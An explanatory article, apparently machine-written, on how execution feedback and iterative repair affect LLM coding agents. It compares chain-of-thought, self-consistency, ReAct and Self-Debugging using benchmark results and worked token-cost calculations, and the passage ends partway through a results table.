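# Execution Feedback and Iterative Code Repair in LLM Agents: When It Helps and What the Extra Calls Cost

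## Open-loop and closed-loop methods, and how their cost is counted

A large language model writes text, including program code, one token (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. People can accept the model's first answer, or they can let it act, show it the result and ask it to continue. The second approach suits code unusually well because a computer can run a program and return something definite, such as a compiler error, an exception, printed output, a failed test or a timing. These results are called execution feedback. A system that repeats this cycle by itself is a coding agent, and examples include Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Each repetition takes at least one more call, which is a paid request to the model. The practical question is how much each extra call improves the chance of success, and under what conditions.

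### One function, four methods

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published a set of Python exercises called HumanEval. One of them asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand at even positions in a list, and adds a few examples: the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. Suppose a model writes this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[1::2] if x % 2 == 1)
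```

The slice `lst[1::2]` takes the second, fourth and sixth elements. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions hold the first, third and fifth elements, and the slice should start at 0. The faulty function returns 1 on the example list.

If the user asked for a single answer, the process ends after one call with the bug still in the code. With chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before the code. It may recall that Python counts from zero, or work through the example by hand and notice that the result is 1 instead of 12. It may also reason fluently and still count from one. Self-consistency samples many such answers and keeps the most common. Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so finding the most common answer requires running the programs and comparing their outputs. The vote selects the right behaviour if most programs return 12 on the example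 list, but it keeps the bug if most count from one. In run-and-repair, a script runs the function on the example and reports that it returned 1 instead of 12. The model reads this result alongside its code and moves the slice, and the script runs the new version.

Only run-and-repair is a closed-loop method, in which the model acts, receives a result from its environment and uses that result to decide its next step. In an open-loop method, the model gets no outside information while it works. *AdaPlanner* (2023), a paper on planning with language models, makes the same distinction using terms from control engineering, where an open-loop system's output depends only on its input. A method can use tools and still be open-loop. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies HuggingGPT, a system that calls other AI models as tools, as open-loop because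 it plans the whole sequence of calls from the user's request and does not revise it as results arrive.

### Reasoning without feedback

The two best-known open-loop methods date from 2022, and their headline results are now dated. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. They also tested prompts that had the model print a row of dots before its answer, so that it spent tokens without reasoning, or give its reasoning after the answer. Both did about as well as prompting without a chain of thought, so the gain seems to come from writing out the steps before answering.

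They examined 50 wrong answers from another model, LaMDA 137B. Of these, 46% had nearly correct reasoning with a small slip, such as an arithmetic error or a missing step. The other 54% came from misreading the problem or from incoherent reasoning. When they passed PaLM's equations to an external calculator, which can correct arithmetic but not a misread problem, the score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

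Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 reasoning chains per question, with some randomness so that they differed, and took the most frequent final answer. PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, a gain of about 18 points for 39 extra calls per question. The method can work even when most chains are wrong, as long as the wrong chains disagree with each other more than the right ones do. It also needs answers that can be counted, and Wang and colleagues restrict it to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set. Within those limits it is a serious alternative to any closed-loop method, and the paper that introduced ReAct, an early closed-loop method, used it as a baseline.

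Since 2025, leading models have reasoned at length by default. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that asking such models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20–80% more time. Users pay for the built-in reasoning even without such a prompt. Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, ran coding agents on 100 repository tasks and could not switch off Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. It generated about 1,100 tokens per turn, compared with 84 for GPT 4.1.

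Reasoning before answering has made a single sample much more competitive on at least some coding tasks. In *Coding Agents with Environment Interaction*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on 228 recent puzzles from the programming site LeetCode. With one sample per puzzle, the two reasoning models solved 69.1% and 62.5%, while a version of Qwen3-235B that answers immediately solved 18.6%. On tasks for Qiskit, a quantum-computing library, Qwen3 did better, solving 52.7% against 42.0% and 43.8% for the reasoning models. The models come from different makers, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of reasoning. The pattern is still roughly what one would expect, because a puzzle statement contains nearly everything needed to solve it, whereas reasoning alone cannot reveal how a particular version of a library behaves. Consistent with this, Sprague, Yin and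 colleagues (2025) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which covers more than 100 papers, that chain-of-thought helps mainly on maths and logic.

### Scoring programs: pass@k and the benchmarks

A test suite gives code a yardstick that essays lack. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw n programs per problem (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

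pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k contains only failures.

How fast pass@k rises with k depends on the chance that a single sample is correct. Codex-12B, the 2021 model introduced with the HumanEval benchmark, got the odd-numbers function right in 17% of samples, so ten fresh samples, each written from the task description alone, would include a correct one about 84% of the time. On a harder exercise, about decoding a scrambled string, its rate was 0.5%, and ten samples would succeed about 5% of the time. Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the correct program among the samples. A later variant, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples and the real tests to pick the correct one. When Chen and colleagues instead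 picked a sample by the probability the model assigned to it, without using the tests, Codex-S solved 44.5%.

HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. MBPP, from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021), has 974 short beginner-level tasks with three tests each, and the tests usually appear in the prompt. The paper also reports an early closed loop in which short hints from a person over four turns raised success from 30% to 65%. The same models generally could not predict a given program's output, which was a good reason to run the program instead.

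*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python repositories on GitHub. The model gets the issue text and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch without seeing the official tests. The patch resolves the issue only if the tests for the issue now pass and the tests for existing behaviour still pass. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

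Scores on SWE-bench Verified need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It also reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions from memory. Memorization is a particular problem when comparing open and closed loops, because a model that already knows the fix gains little from running code.

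### Choosing a program and repairing one

Execution can be used for selection or for repair. In selection, a script runs several finished programs and keeps the best, without returning the results to the model. In repair, the script returns the result to the model, which then tries again. Reports of "using test feedback" can mean either method, and the two behave differently.

Menet and colleagues ran both on Qwen3 for ten rounds each, using tests the model wrote. They then repeated the repair runs with the benchmark's tests as feedback.

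| Tasks solved by Qwen3-235B (%) | LeetCode | Qiskit | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 18.6 | 52.7 | 27.4 |
| Ten samples, one selected by self-written tests | 25.1 | 63.2 | 35.4 |
| Ten rounds of repair, self-written tests | 72.1 | 56.2 | 33.1 |
| Ten samples, at least one correct (pass@10) | 28.6 | 67.8 | 46.4 |
| Ten rounds of repair, benchmark's tests | 72.1 | 72.3 | 63.8 |

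Selection can never do better than pass@10, because it can only choose among the ten sampled programs. On LeetCode, pass@10 was 28.6%, and repair scored far higher. On Qiskit, the ten samples already included good programs, and selecting one beat repair. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks draw on many external libraries, repair scored modestly higher than the single sample, but the feedback did not produce this gain, since the score fell by 0.3 points between the first round and the tenth.

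On LeetCode, ten rounds of repair brought Qwen3 to 72.1%, but one of the reasoning models scored about the same with a single answer. The reasoning models used feedback much less effectively in the same set-up. Ten rounds of repair also use more tokens than ten fresh samples, since each round also reads the earlier ones. A method can therefore do better per round but still lose at an equal token budget.

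### Where the feedback comes from

Whether feedback exposes the bug in the faulty `solution` function depends on where the feedback comes from. A compiler or interpreter checks whether code is well formed and reports exceptions when it runs, so it would find nothing wrong with this function. Given tests, which come with the task, would catch the bug if they included the example list. Self-written tests might miss it, because a model that mistakenly counts positions from one can write a test expecting 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1], which its program will pass. A wrong program that satisfies the tests the agent ran is called a false pass. It is worse than an ordinary failure because it ends the repair loop.

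Agents also get feedback from other tools, including file search, a shell, a debugger, and a profiler that times the code. Another model can also read the program and comment on it. Its comments may identify the slice, but unless it runs something, they are opinions and add no new facts about what the program does.

Menet and colleagues put the limit on self-written tests into a formula. They treat repair as a sequence of bets and add up the shortfall against the best possible program over T rounds. The total is at most

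β√(C·T·γ) + T·Δ

β and C come from the assumptions about the problem, and γ measures how much the model can still learn from test results. The left-hand term covers what the model can learn by running code, such as syntax and library behaviour. It normally grows more slowly than T, so its average per round shrinks. The Δ term covers what the task description leaves open, and it stays the same in every round, however many tests the model writes and runs. The derivation assumes normally distributed rewards, which the paper acknowledges is a stylised simplification, so I would not rely on the constants. The qualitative prediction held up in one direct check. When the Qiskit tasks included descriptions of the official tests, with input-output examples where possible, the gain from ten rounds of repair rose from 3.2 points to 7.1.

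### What a loop costs

Providers charge separately for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. In Gao and Peng's experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. A turn is one action by the model and one reply from the environment. A typical agent resends the whole conversation at every turn, so providers bill the early tokens many times.

Let the opening prompt have P tokens, and let each turn add d tokens of actions and replies. At turn t the model reads P + (t−1)·d tokens. Summed over T turns, that is

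T·P + d·T(T−1)/2

With a prompt of P = 5,000 tokens, d = 2,000 tokens added per turn and T = 20 turns, the model reads 480,000 tokens in total, of which 100,000 come from the prompt and 380,000 from the growing history. Drawing twenty fresh samples from the same prompt requires reading only 100,000. After the sixth turn, the history accounts for more of the total than the prompt does. Because the history total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, forty turns would require reading 1.76 million tokens, nearly four times as many as twenty.

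Repair can use fewer output tokens than fresh sampling. A repair turn may write a one-line edit where a fresh sample writes the whole program, and a reasoning model may have to work through the problem again for each sample. In long agent runs, though, input tokens account for most of the cost. On Gao and Peng's 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4 Sonnet took 5,704 turns, read 186 million tokens and wrote 1.8 million. This cost $585, about 95% of it for input.

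That total charges full price for every token read, but prompt caching can lower it. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same tokens. Those repeated tokens are charged at roughly a tenth of the normal price, according to *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). An agent's conversation suits caching because each turn appends to the last. In the worked example, 43,000 of the loop's 480,000 tokens are new and the other 437,000 are repeats. With repeats at a tenth of the price, the loop costs as much as 86,700 full-price tokens. Fresh samples also share a prompt, so caching reduces their cost from 100,000 tokens to the equivalent of 14,500. The loop therefore becomes much cheaper in dollars but slightly more expensive relative to fresh samples, at six times their price instead of 4.8. Caching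 reduces the coefficient of the square term but does not remove the term.

Measured savings from caching vary by provider. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) ran web-research agents with a 10,000-token system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of every request. With the best caching strategy for each model, costs fell by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the wait for the first token fell by 6–31%. Most of the saving came from the fixed instructions. The proportions may well differ in a coding agent with a long history.

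The discount is also easy to lose. The match must be exact from the first token, so a clock time at the top of the prompt means everything after it is billed at full price. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching defects in ten popular open-source agents and found that 108 of them raised the bill without producing an error. Shortening the history to save tokens can also raise the bill, because it changes the text that the cache has to match. A slow test suite can have the same effect. Anthropic cut its default cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes, and if a test run outlasts the cache, the next turn is billed at full price.

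The model provider's invoice leaves out some things, including how long a method takes. Twenty independent samples can run in parallel, but the turns of a loop must run one after another. Gao and Peng use the number of turns as a rough proxy for time, and report medians of 41 to 58 turns per task for five leading agents on SWE-bench Verified.

Closed-loop methods also need somewhere to run the code. Chen and colleagues had to build a sandbox, an isolated environment, before they could safely execute programs from an untrusted model. Whole repositories take more work because each needs the right versions of Python and its libraries. OpenAI found that unreliable set-ups in the original SWE-bench could make tests fail regardless of the patch, and helped develop a new test system that uses Docker containers, packaged environments that behave the same on different machines. Even so, Epoch AI's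 *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations use only the 484 of 500 tasks that the organisation has validated on its own infrastructure. In a closed loop, a broken environment can both distort the final score and lead the agent to repair code that was already correct.

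## ReAct: reasoning interleaved with actions and observations

In ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, a model writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and reasons again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ReAct*, 2022) tested this loop on question answering, fact checking, a household game and online shopping. None of these is a programming task, but coding agents now run the same loop with shell commands and tests in place of searches. The experiments also removed the reasoning and the feedback separately, which helps show what each contributes.

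### How the loop works

At step t, an agent receives an observation oₜ from its environment and chooses an action aₜ. The choice depends on the context, which is the record of everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent's policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. For a language model, the context is the text it reads and the action is the text it writes next.

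ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. A thought is an action from L. It has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation, so the only thing that changes is the context:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought)

A thought can therefore help only by being there to read when the model chooses its later actions.

HotpotQA, one of the four benchmarks, consists of questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues gave the model each question without the passages and let it use three actions. `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or five similar names if there is no such page. `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find function in a browser. `finish[answer]` submits an answer and ends the run.

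The model, PaLM-540B, had no special training for this format. It imitated six worked examples that the researchers wrote by hand and put in the prompt. One example asks how high the land lies in the region reached by the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. It runs as follows:

1. The first thought splits the task into finding the region and then finding its elevation. `search[Colorado orogeny]` returns an introduction with nothing about an eastern sector.
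2. The next thought notes the gap, and `lookup[eastern sector]` finds a sentence that names the High Plains.
3. `search[High Plains]` returns a page explaining that the name can mean two different regions.
4. The next thought picks the American one, and `search[High Plains (United States)]` gives a range of 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last thought states the answer, and `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` submits it.

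A plan written in advance could have included the third step only if the model already knew which region to look for, and it would probably have missed the ambiguous page name.

### HotpotQA and FEVER: looking facts up

FEVER is a fact-checking benchmark in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or has too little information to tell. Yao and colleagues made the baselines for both benchmarks by deleting parts of the worked examples. They removed the actions and observations to get a chain-of-thought baseline, and the thoughts to get one that only acts and observes. They also ran self-consistency, which takes a majority vote, over 21 sampled chains of thought.

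The ReAct paper also combines ReAct with self-consistency in two ways. In one, the agent starts with ReAct and falls back to self-consistency if it has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Allowing more steps did not improve ReAct's results. In the other, the model first samples n chains of thought and turns to ReAct if the most common answer appears fewer than n/2 times. A split vote suggests that the model does not know the relevant facts, so looking them up is more likely to be worth the extra steps.

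| PaLM-540B | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) | Calls per HotpotQA question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | 1 |
| Self-consistency | 33.4 | 60.4 | 21 |
| Acting without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 | up to 7 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | up to 7 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 | up to 7, plus 21 if there is no answer |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 | 21, plus up to 7 if the vote is split |

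The call counts are based on one call producing both a thought and the action after it. On FEVER, the acting methods are limited to five calls instead of seven.

On HotpotQA, ReAct used up to seven calls and scored two points below a single chain of thought, while acting without thoughts did worse than answering directly. On FEVER, ReAct scored 4.6 points above chain-of-thought. Acting without thoughts accounted for 2.6 of those points, and adding thoughts brought the other 2.0. The search tool was deliberately weak and needed nearly exact page names, so better retrieval might have produced higher scores.

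The combinations did better than either method alone. The largest gain relative to the extra calls was on FEVER, where switching to ReAct after a split vote scored 4.2 points higher than self-consistency alone. This added at most five calls per claim, and only for claims where the vote was split. All these scores were far below those of specialised systems trained on each task, which reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

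Both combinations also matched 21-sample self-consistency with only three to five samples. However, a ReAct run uses more tokens than a chain of thought because the model rereads the worked examples and all the retrieved text. *Mission Impossible* (2025), a later paper on question answering, measured averages of 582 tokens and 1.6 seconds per HotpotQA question for chain-of-thought, and 16,699 tokens and 23.7 seconds for ReAct. At those rates, 21 chains of thought use about 12,200 tokens, fewer than one ReAct run.

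If ReAct goes first, it runs on every question, and the combination uses more tokens than 21-sample self-consistency even if it never falls back to sampling. If five samples go first and a share p of questions then needs ReAct, the average is 2,910 + 16,699p tokens per question, which is less than 21 samples use if p is below about 56%. This threshold is only rough because the figures come from a different set-up. It would also change with the price of input tokens relative to output tokens. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) found that ReAct wrote only about five times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, so much of the difference in total tokens is probably input.

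### Different methods, different failures

To see why ReAct and chain-of-thought scored so similarly on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues hand-labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs of each.

| Cause of failure (% of wrong answers) | Chain-of-thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56 | 0 |
| Reasoning error, including repeated loops | 16 | 47 |
| Search returned nothing useful | – | 23 |
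| Acceptable answer that did not match the label | 28 | 29 |

Both methods got about 70% of the questions wrong. If these small samples are representative, invented facts caused chain-of-thought to fail on roughly 40% of all questions. ReAct removed those failures, but reasoning errors and useless searches caused it to fail on a similar share. In one frequent error specific to ReAct, the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and never left the loop. The researchers suspected that this happened because the model always chose the most probable next token.

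Despite the 0%, ReAct still made up reasoning or facts in 6% of its correct runs, compared with 14% for chain-of-thought. One question was which of two board games came out first, San Marco or About Time. The search for About Time found nothing. The model then wrote that About Time was a 2013 film and correctly concluded that San Marco came first, though the observation had contributed nothing to that answer.

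ReAct was also hard to learn from a prompt alone. With PaLM 8B and 62B, it was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. After these models were trained on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, ReAct became the best of the four, and the trained 62B model beat the 540B model with any of the prompting methods. For repeated use, training a smaller model once could therefore be better value than paying for a larger model on every call.

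### ALFWorld and WebShop: what the thoughts add

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. The player types commands such as `go to cabinet 1` to complete one of six types of task, for example putting a clean knife on a countertop. A game can have more than 50 locations, and the player has to visit them to find out what they hold. Yao and colleagues used 134 games, and each prompt included two worked examples of the same type of task as the game.

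ReAct solved 71% of the games, compared with 45% for acting without thoughts and 37% for BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games per task type. The 71% and 45% are each the best result from six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across the six prompts, and its worst result was 48%.

The scores for separate task types make the gap look smaller still. Acting without thoughts scores between 41% and 88% depending on the task type. Weighting these scores by the number of games gives about 64%, far above the reported 45%, probably because the researchers chose the best prompt separately for each type. The same calculation gives about 76% for ReAct, so its lead would be 12 points instead of 26.

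WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. On 500 requests, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for an agent that acted without thoughts. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

These gains measure the value of reasoning rather than feedback, because the agent without thoughts also saw an observation after every action. In the clean-knife game, that agent found a knife, carried it to a countertop and tried to clean it in a sink it had not walked to. The game reported that nothing happened, and the agent repeated the same few commands until the run ended. The agent with thoughts wrote down after picking up the knife that it next had to go to the sink, and it finished the task.

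The content of the thoughts mattered too. Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-control method, inserts text between actions to describe the surroundings and the goal. Yao and colleagues imitated it by limiting thoughts to the goal and the current subgoal, leaving out reasoning about when a subgoal was complete and where an object was likely to be. The best prompt in this style reached 53%. In the knife game, the model kept writing that it needed a clean knife, but it picked up a dirty one and put it on the countertop without cleaning it.

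Thoughts also add calls. In ALFWorld, each thought takes its own step, to which the script replies "OK". The successful knife run took 16 commands and 5 thoughts, so the reasoning added just under a third to the number of steps, which is a small increase if it prevents an endless loop.

### Did the worked examples do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued instead that these results come mostly from the model copying worked examples that closely resemble the task, and that the thoughts contribute little. To test this, they changed the examples in the ALFWorld prompts but not the games. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), the expanded version of the study, added runs without thoughts.

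| ALFWorld games solved (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without thoughts | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by empty encouragement | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One of two examples from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
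| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Six examples, one per task type | 32.0 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |

The models do depend on the examples. When both examples came from another task type, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Part of the reason may be that the prompt doesn't list the available commands, so a model has to learn them from the examples. A model asked to heat something saw only examples of putting objects down and had to guess the command for heating. Missing commands can't be the whole explanation, because heating examples include picking up and putting down, yet with them GPT-3.5 Instruct's success at simply placing an object fell from 18% to zero.

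The last row suggests that including one example of each task type in the prompt is a partial remedy. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did about as well as with the usual ReAct prompt, and Claude 3 Opus did somewhat worse. However, the researchers always put the matching example last, the position that had worked best for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these scores still relied on knowing the task type in advance. The longer prompt also costs more at every step.

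The resemblance between examples and tasks cannot explain why PaLM did better with thoughts, since the prompts without thoughts used the same example games. The results in the first row are a more serious challenge to ReAct, because two of the four models did better without thoughts, GPT-4 by 43 points. But replacing Claude 3 Opus's thoughts with the advice to take a deep breath cut its score by nearly half, so the content of the thoughts did matter for that model. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games each, so a ten-point difference is six games. Written thoughts seem to help some models and hinder others.

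Some of the remaining evidence is weaker than it looks. Verma and colleagues also replaced object names in the examples with synonyms, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's score dropped to 1.6%. But their text replacement also damaged other words, turning "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". On WebShop, Bhambri and colleagues found no more than 8% success for any model or prompt. *ReAct Prompting*, the official code page, lists 35.8% for GPT-3, so something else in the set-up probably differed. Comparisons between prompts that all score 8% or less are also not very informative.

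Output format also affects these scores. GPT-4o got zero in ALFWorld because it added explanations to its commands. The Claude models got zero until the prompt told them to write only the action, and that same instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. The problem persists with later models. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct solved 61% of the games with Qwen3-235B, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 it kept producing commands that the game could not parse.

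A newer model does not guarantee a better ALFWorld score either. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 38.8% for ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini, with 95.8% on simple placing tasks, 0% on cleaning tasks and widely varying results on the rest. This unevenness would fit the objection that ReAct depends on familiar examples, but missing commands could also cause it.

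ALFWorld may be a poor test of reasoning. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) showed that a routine can solve the game by searching places in a fixed order and using one observed fact about each container. The paper also found that several agents trained on the game mostly ignored messages that an action had failed. An agent can therefore score well while using only a small part of its feedback.

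### The loop in current agents

In 2022, a script had to find and interpret the action in the model's text. Current agents use tool calls, in which the model names a function and its arguments in a structured format, and a program runs the function and adds the output to the context. The sequence of reasoning, action and observation is the same as in ReAct. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models built for agent work, calls this pattern interleaved thinking and describes it as part of how the models operate, so it no longer depends on a clever prompt. Reflexion, which retries tasks using written lessons from failure, also builds on ReAct.

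The strongest models now depend much less on worked examples. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots through tool calls without demonstrations or task-specific training, and beat π0.5, a specialised robot-control model, on all five groups of tasks. It completed 42 of 76 tasks whether or not it had to state an intention with each action. The model may reason before it acts in both cases, so the result shows only that the extra written statement was redundant.

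The number of model calls still grows with the number of actions. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) recorded one call per action for a ReAct agent, or about 36 calls per episode across four game environments. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which tests agents on updating code repositories for newer library versions, had to give certain models one call for reasoning and another for the tool, doubling the calls per observation. Most of the tokens are input, as with coding agents. Bhambri and colleagues estimated that 134 ALFWorld games used 14 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens, or about 104,000 and 1,100 per game.

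Recent training experiments support the idea that agents benefit from both reasoning and observations. *PACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to use tools with the help of expert runs. Removing the expert's reasoning from the context used in reinforcement learning lowered the score on one benchmark from 33.2 to 26.1, and removing the tools' responses lowered it to 25.9. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a web agent on a stronger model's runs and found that deleting the reasoning reduced success from 41.5% to 33.6%. Cutting each piece of reasoning short instead reduced success to 31.0% or less, perhaps because the agent learned to stop reasoning partway through.

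Studies disagree on whether an agent should keep its old thoughts in context. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports consistent gains from keeping them, especially in software engineering and long searches, and *DeepTool* (2026) found improvements on all seven of its benchmarks. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) found the opposite on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, where deleting all past thoughts raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 and cut token use by 63%. Models trained to carry their thoughts forward may depend on them more, which would explain some of the disagreement. For other agents, the old observations may already contain most of what the next step needs, and removing the thoughts is easy to test.

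## Self-Debugging: repairing code from test results and explanations

In Self-Debugging, a method for code, the model writes a program, explains it, gets a verdict and revises it. This routine is fixed, whereas a ReAct agent chooses its own next action. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports results with and without tests, and with and without explanations. These comparisons help separate the value of running code from the value of reasoning about it.

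### Three steps and four kinds of feedback

In a full turn, the model writes a program (generation), describes what it does (explanation), and gets a message about whether it is correct (feedback). The message is based on either test results or the model's own judgement, and it goes into the prompt for the next version. The loop stops when the program is judged correct or after ten turns, and most successful repairs finished within three. The models had no special training and learned the routine from worked examples in the prompt.

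The feedback can take four forms. The table shows each one for the first section's faulty `solution` function, which should add up the odd numbers at even positions.

| Feedback | What the model would read |
|---|---|
| Simple | The code is wrong. Please fix it. |
| Unit test | `solution([5, 8, 7, 1])` returned 1, but the test expects 12. |
| Explanation | The function takes every second element, starting with the second, and adds up the odd ones. |
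| Execution trace | `lst[1::2]` is [8, 1]. 8 is even, so skip it. 1 is odd, so the total is 1. |

The model writes the "execution trace" itself by working through the code on a sample input, so the name is misleading: the intermediate values do not come from a real run. A model that counts positions from one could write that `lst[1::2]` is [5, 7] and conclude that the function works. Explanations and traces are therefore both reasoning, and only the test result is execution feedback. Even the simple message contains some execution feedback if a script has used tests to decide that the code is wrong.

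### The SQL example

One of the worked examples in the prompt is a database question: which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders? The database has a table of customers and a table of orders, and each order has one status. The model writes three queries in SQL, a database language:

1. The first selects orders whose status is "On Road" OR "Shipped". It runs without error and returns the name George, which looks like a perfectly good answer. The mistake comes to light when the model explains that the query finds customers with either status and compares this with the word "both" in the question.
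2. The second replaces OR with AND. No single order can have two statuses, so the result is empty. An empty result could also mean that no customer qualifies, but the model's explanation points out that the two conditions exclude each other.
3. The third finds the customers with an "On Road" order and those with a "Shipped" order separately, then uses INTERSECT to keep the names on both lists. The model judges this correct and stops.

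The last query matches names instead of customer numbers, so it would still return a wrong answer if two customers called George had one order each. Without a test, the loop can fix this only if the model notices it.

The researchers supplied this example as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often a model can do the same unaided. One question from the benchmark itself asked for countries where English and French are official languages. The model's first query found countries where people speak both, but after explaining the query, the model noticed the difference and added the missing condition.

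### Results on three benchmarks

Spider, the source of these SQL questions, provides no tests, so the model has to judge its own queries. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, each with ten tests, and the model gets all ten. Chen, Lin and colleagues used 500 problems from MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, and gave the model only the first of each problem's three tests. They tested Codex (a later version than the one in the HumanEval paper), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters.

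| Tasks solved (%) | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider: no repair | 81.3 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| Simple message | 81.3 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Simple message and explanation | 84.1 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| TransCoder: no repair | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
| Simple message | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
| Test results | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 76.4 |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
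| Test results and self-written trace | 87.9 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| MBPP: no repair | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 47.2 |
| Simple message | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 50.6 |
| Test results | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 52.2 |
| Test results and explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| Test results and self-written trace | 70.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 53.2 |

The abstract reports gains of 2–3 points on Spider and 9 points on its hardest queries, but those figures are for Codex. The other three models gained about one point or less. The abstract also reports gains of up to 12 points with tests, though the largest gain in the table is 13.1 points, for GPT-4 on TransCoder.

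### What tests add and what explanation adds

Chen, Lin and colleagues repeated the TransCoder and MBPP experiments without running any tests during repair, so the model had to decide whether its code was correct. The next table compares the largest gain from any type of feedback in each case.

| Largest gain (points) | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, with tests | 12.1 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
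| TransCoder, without tests | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
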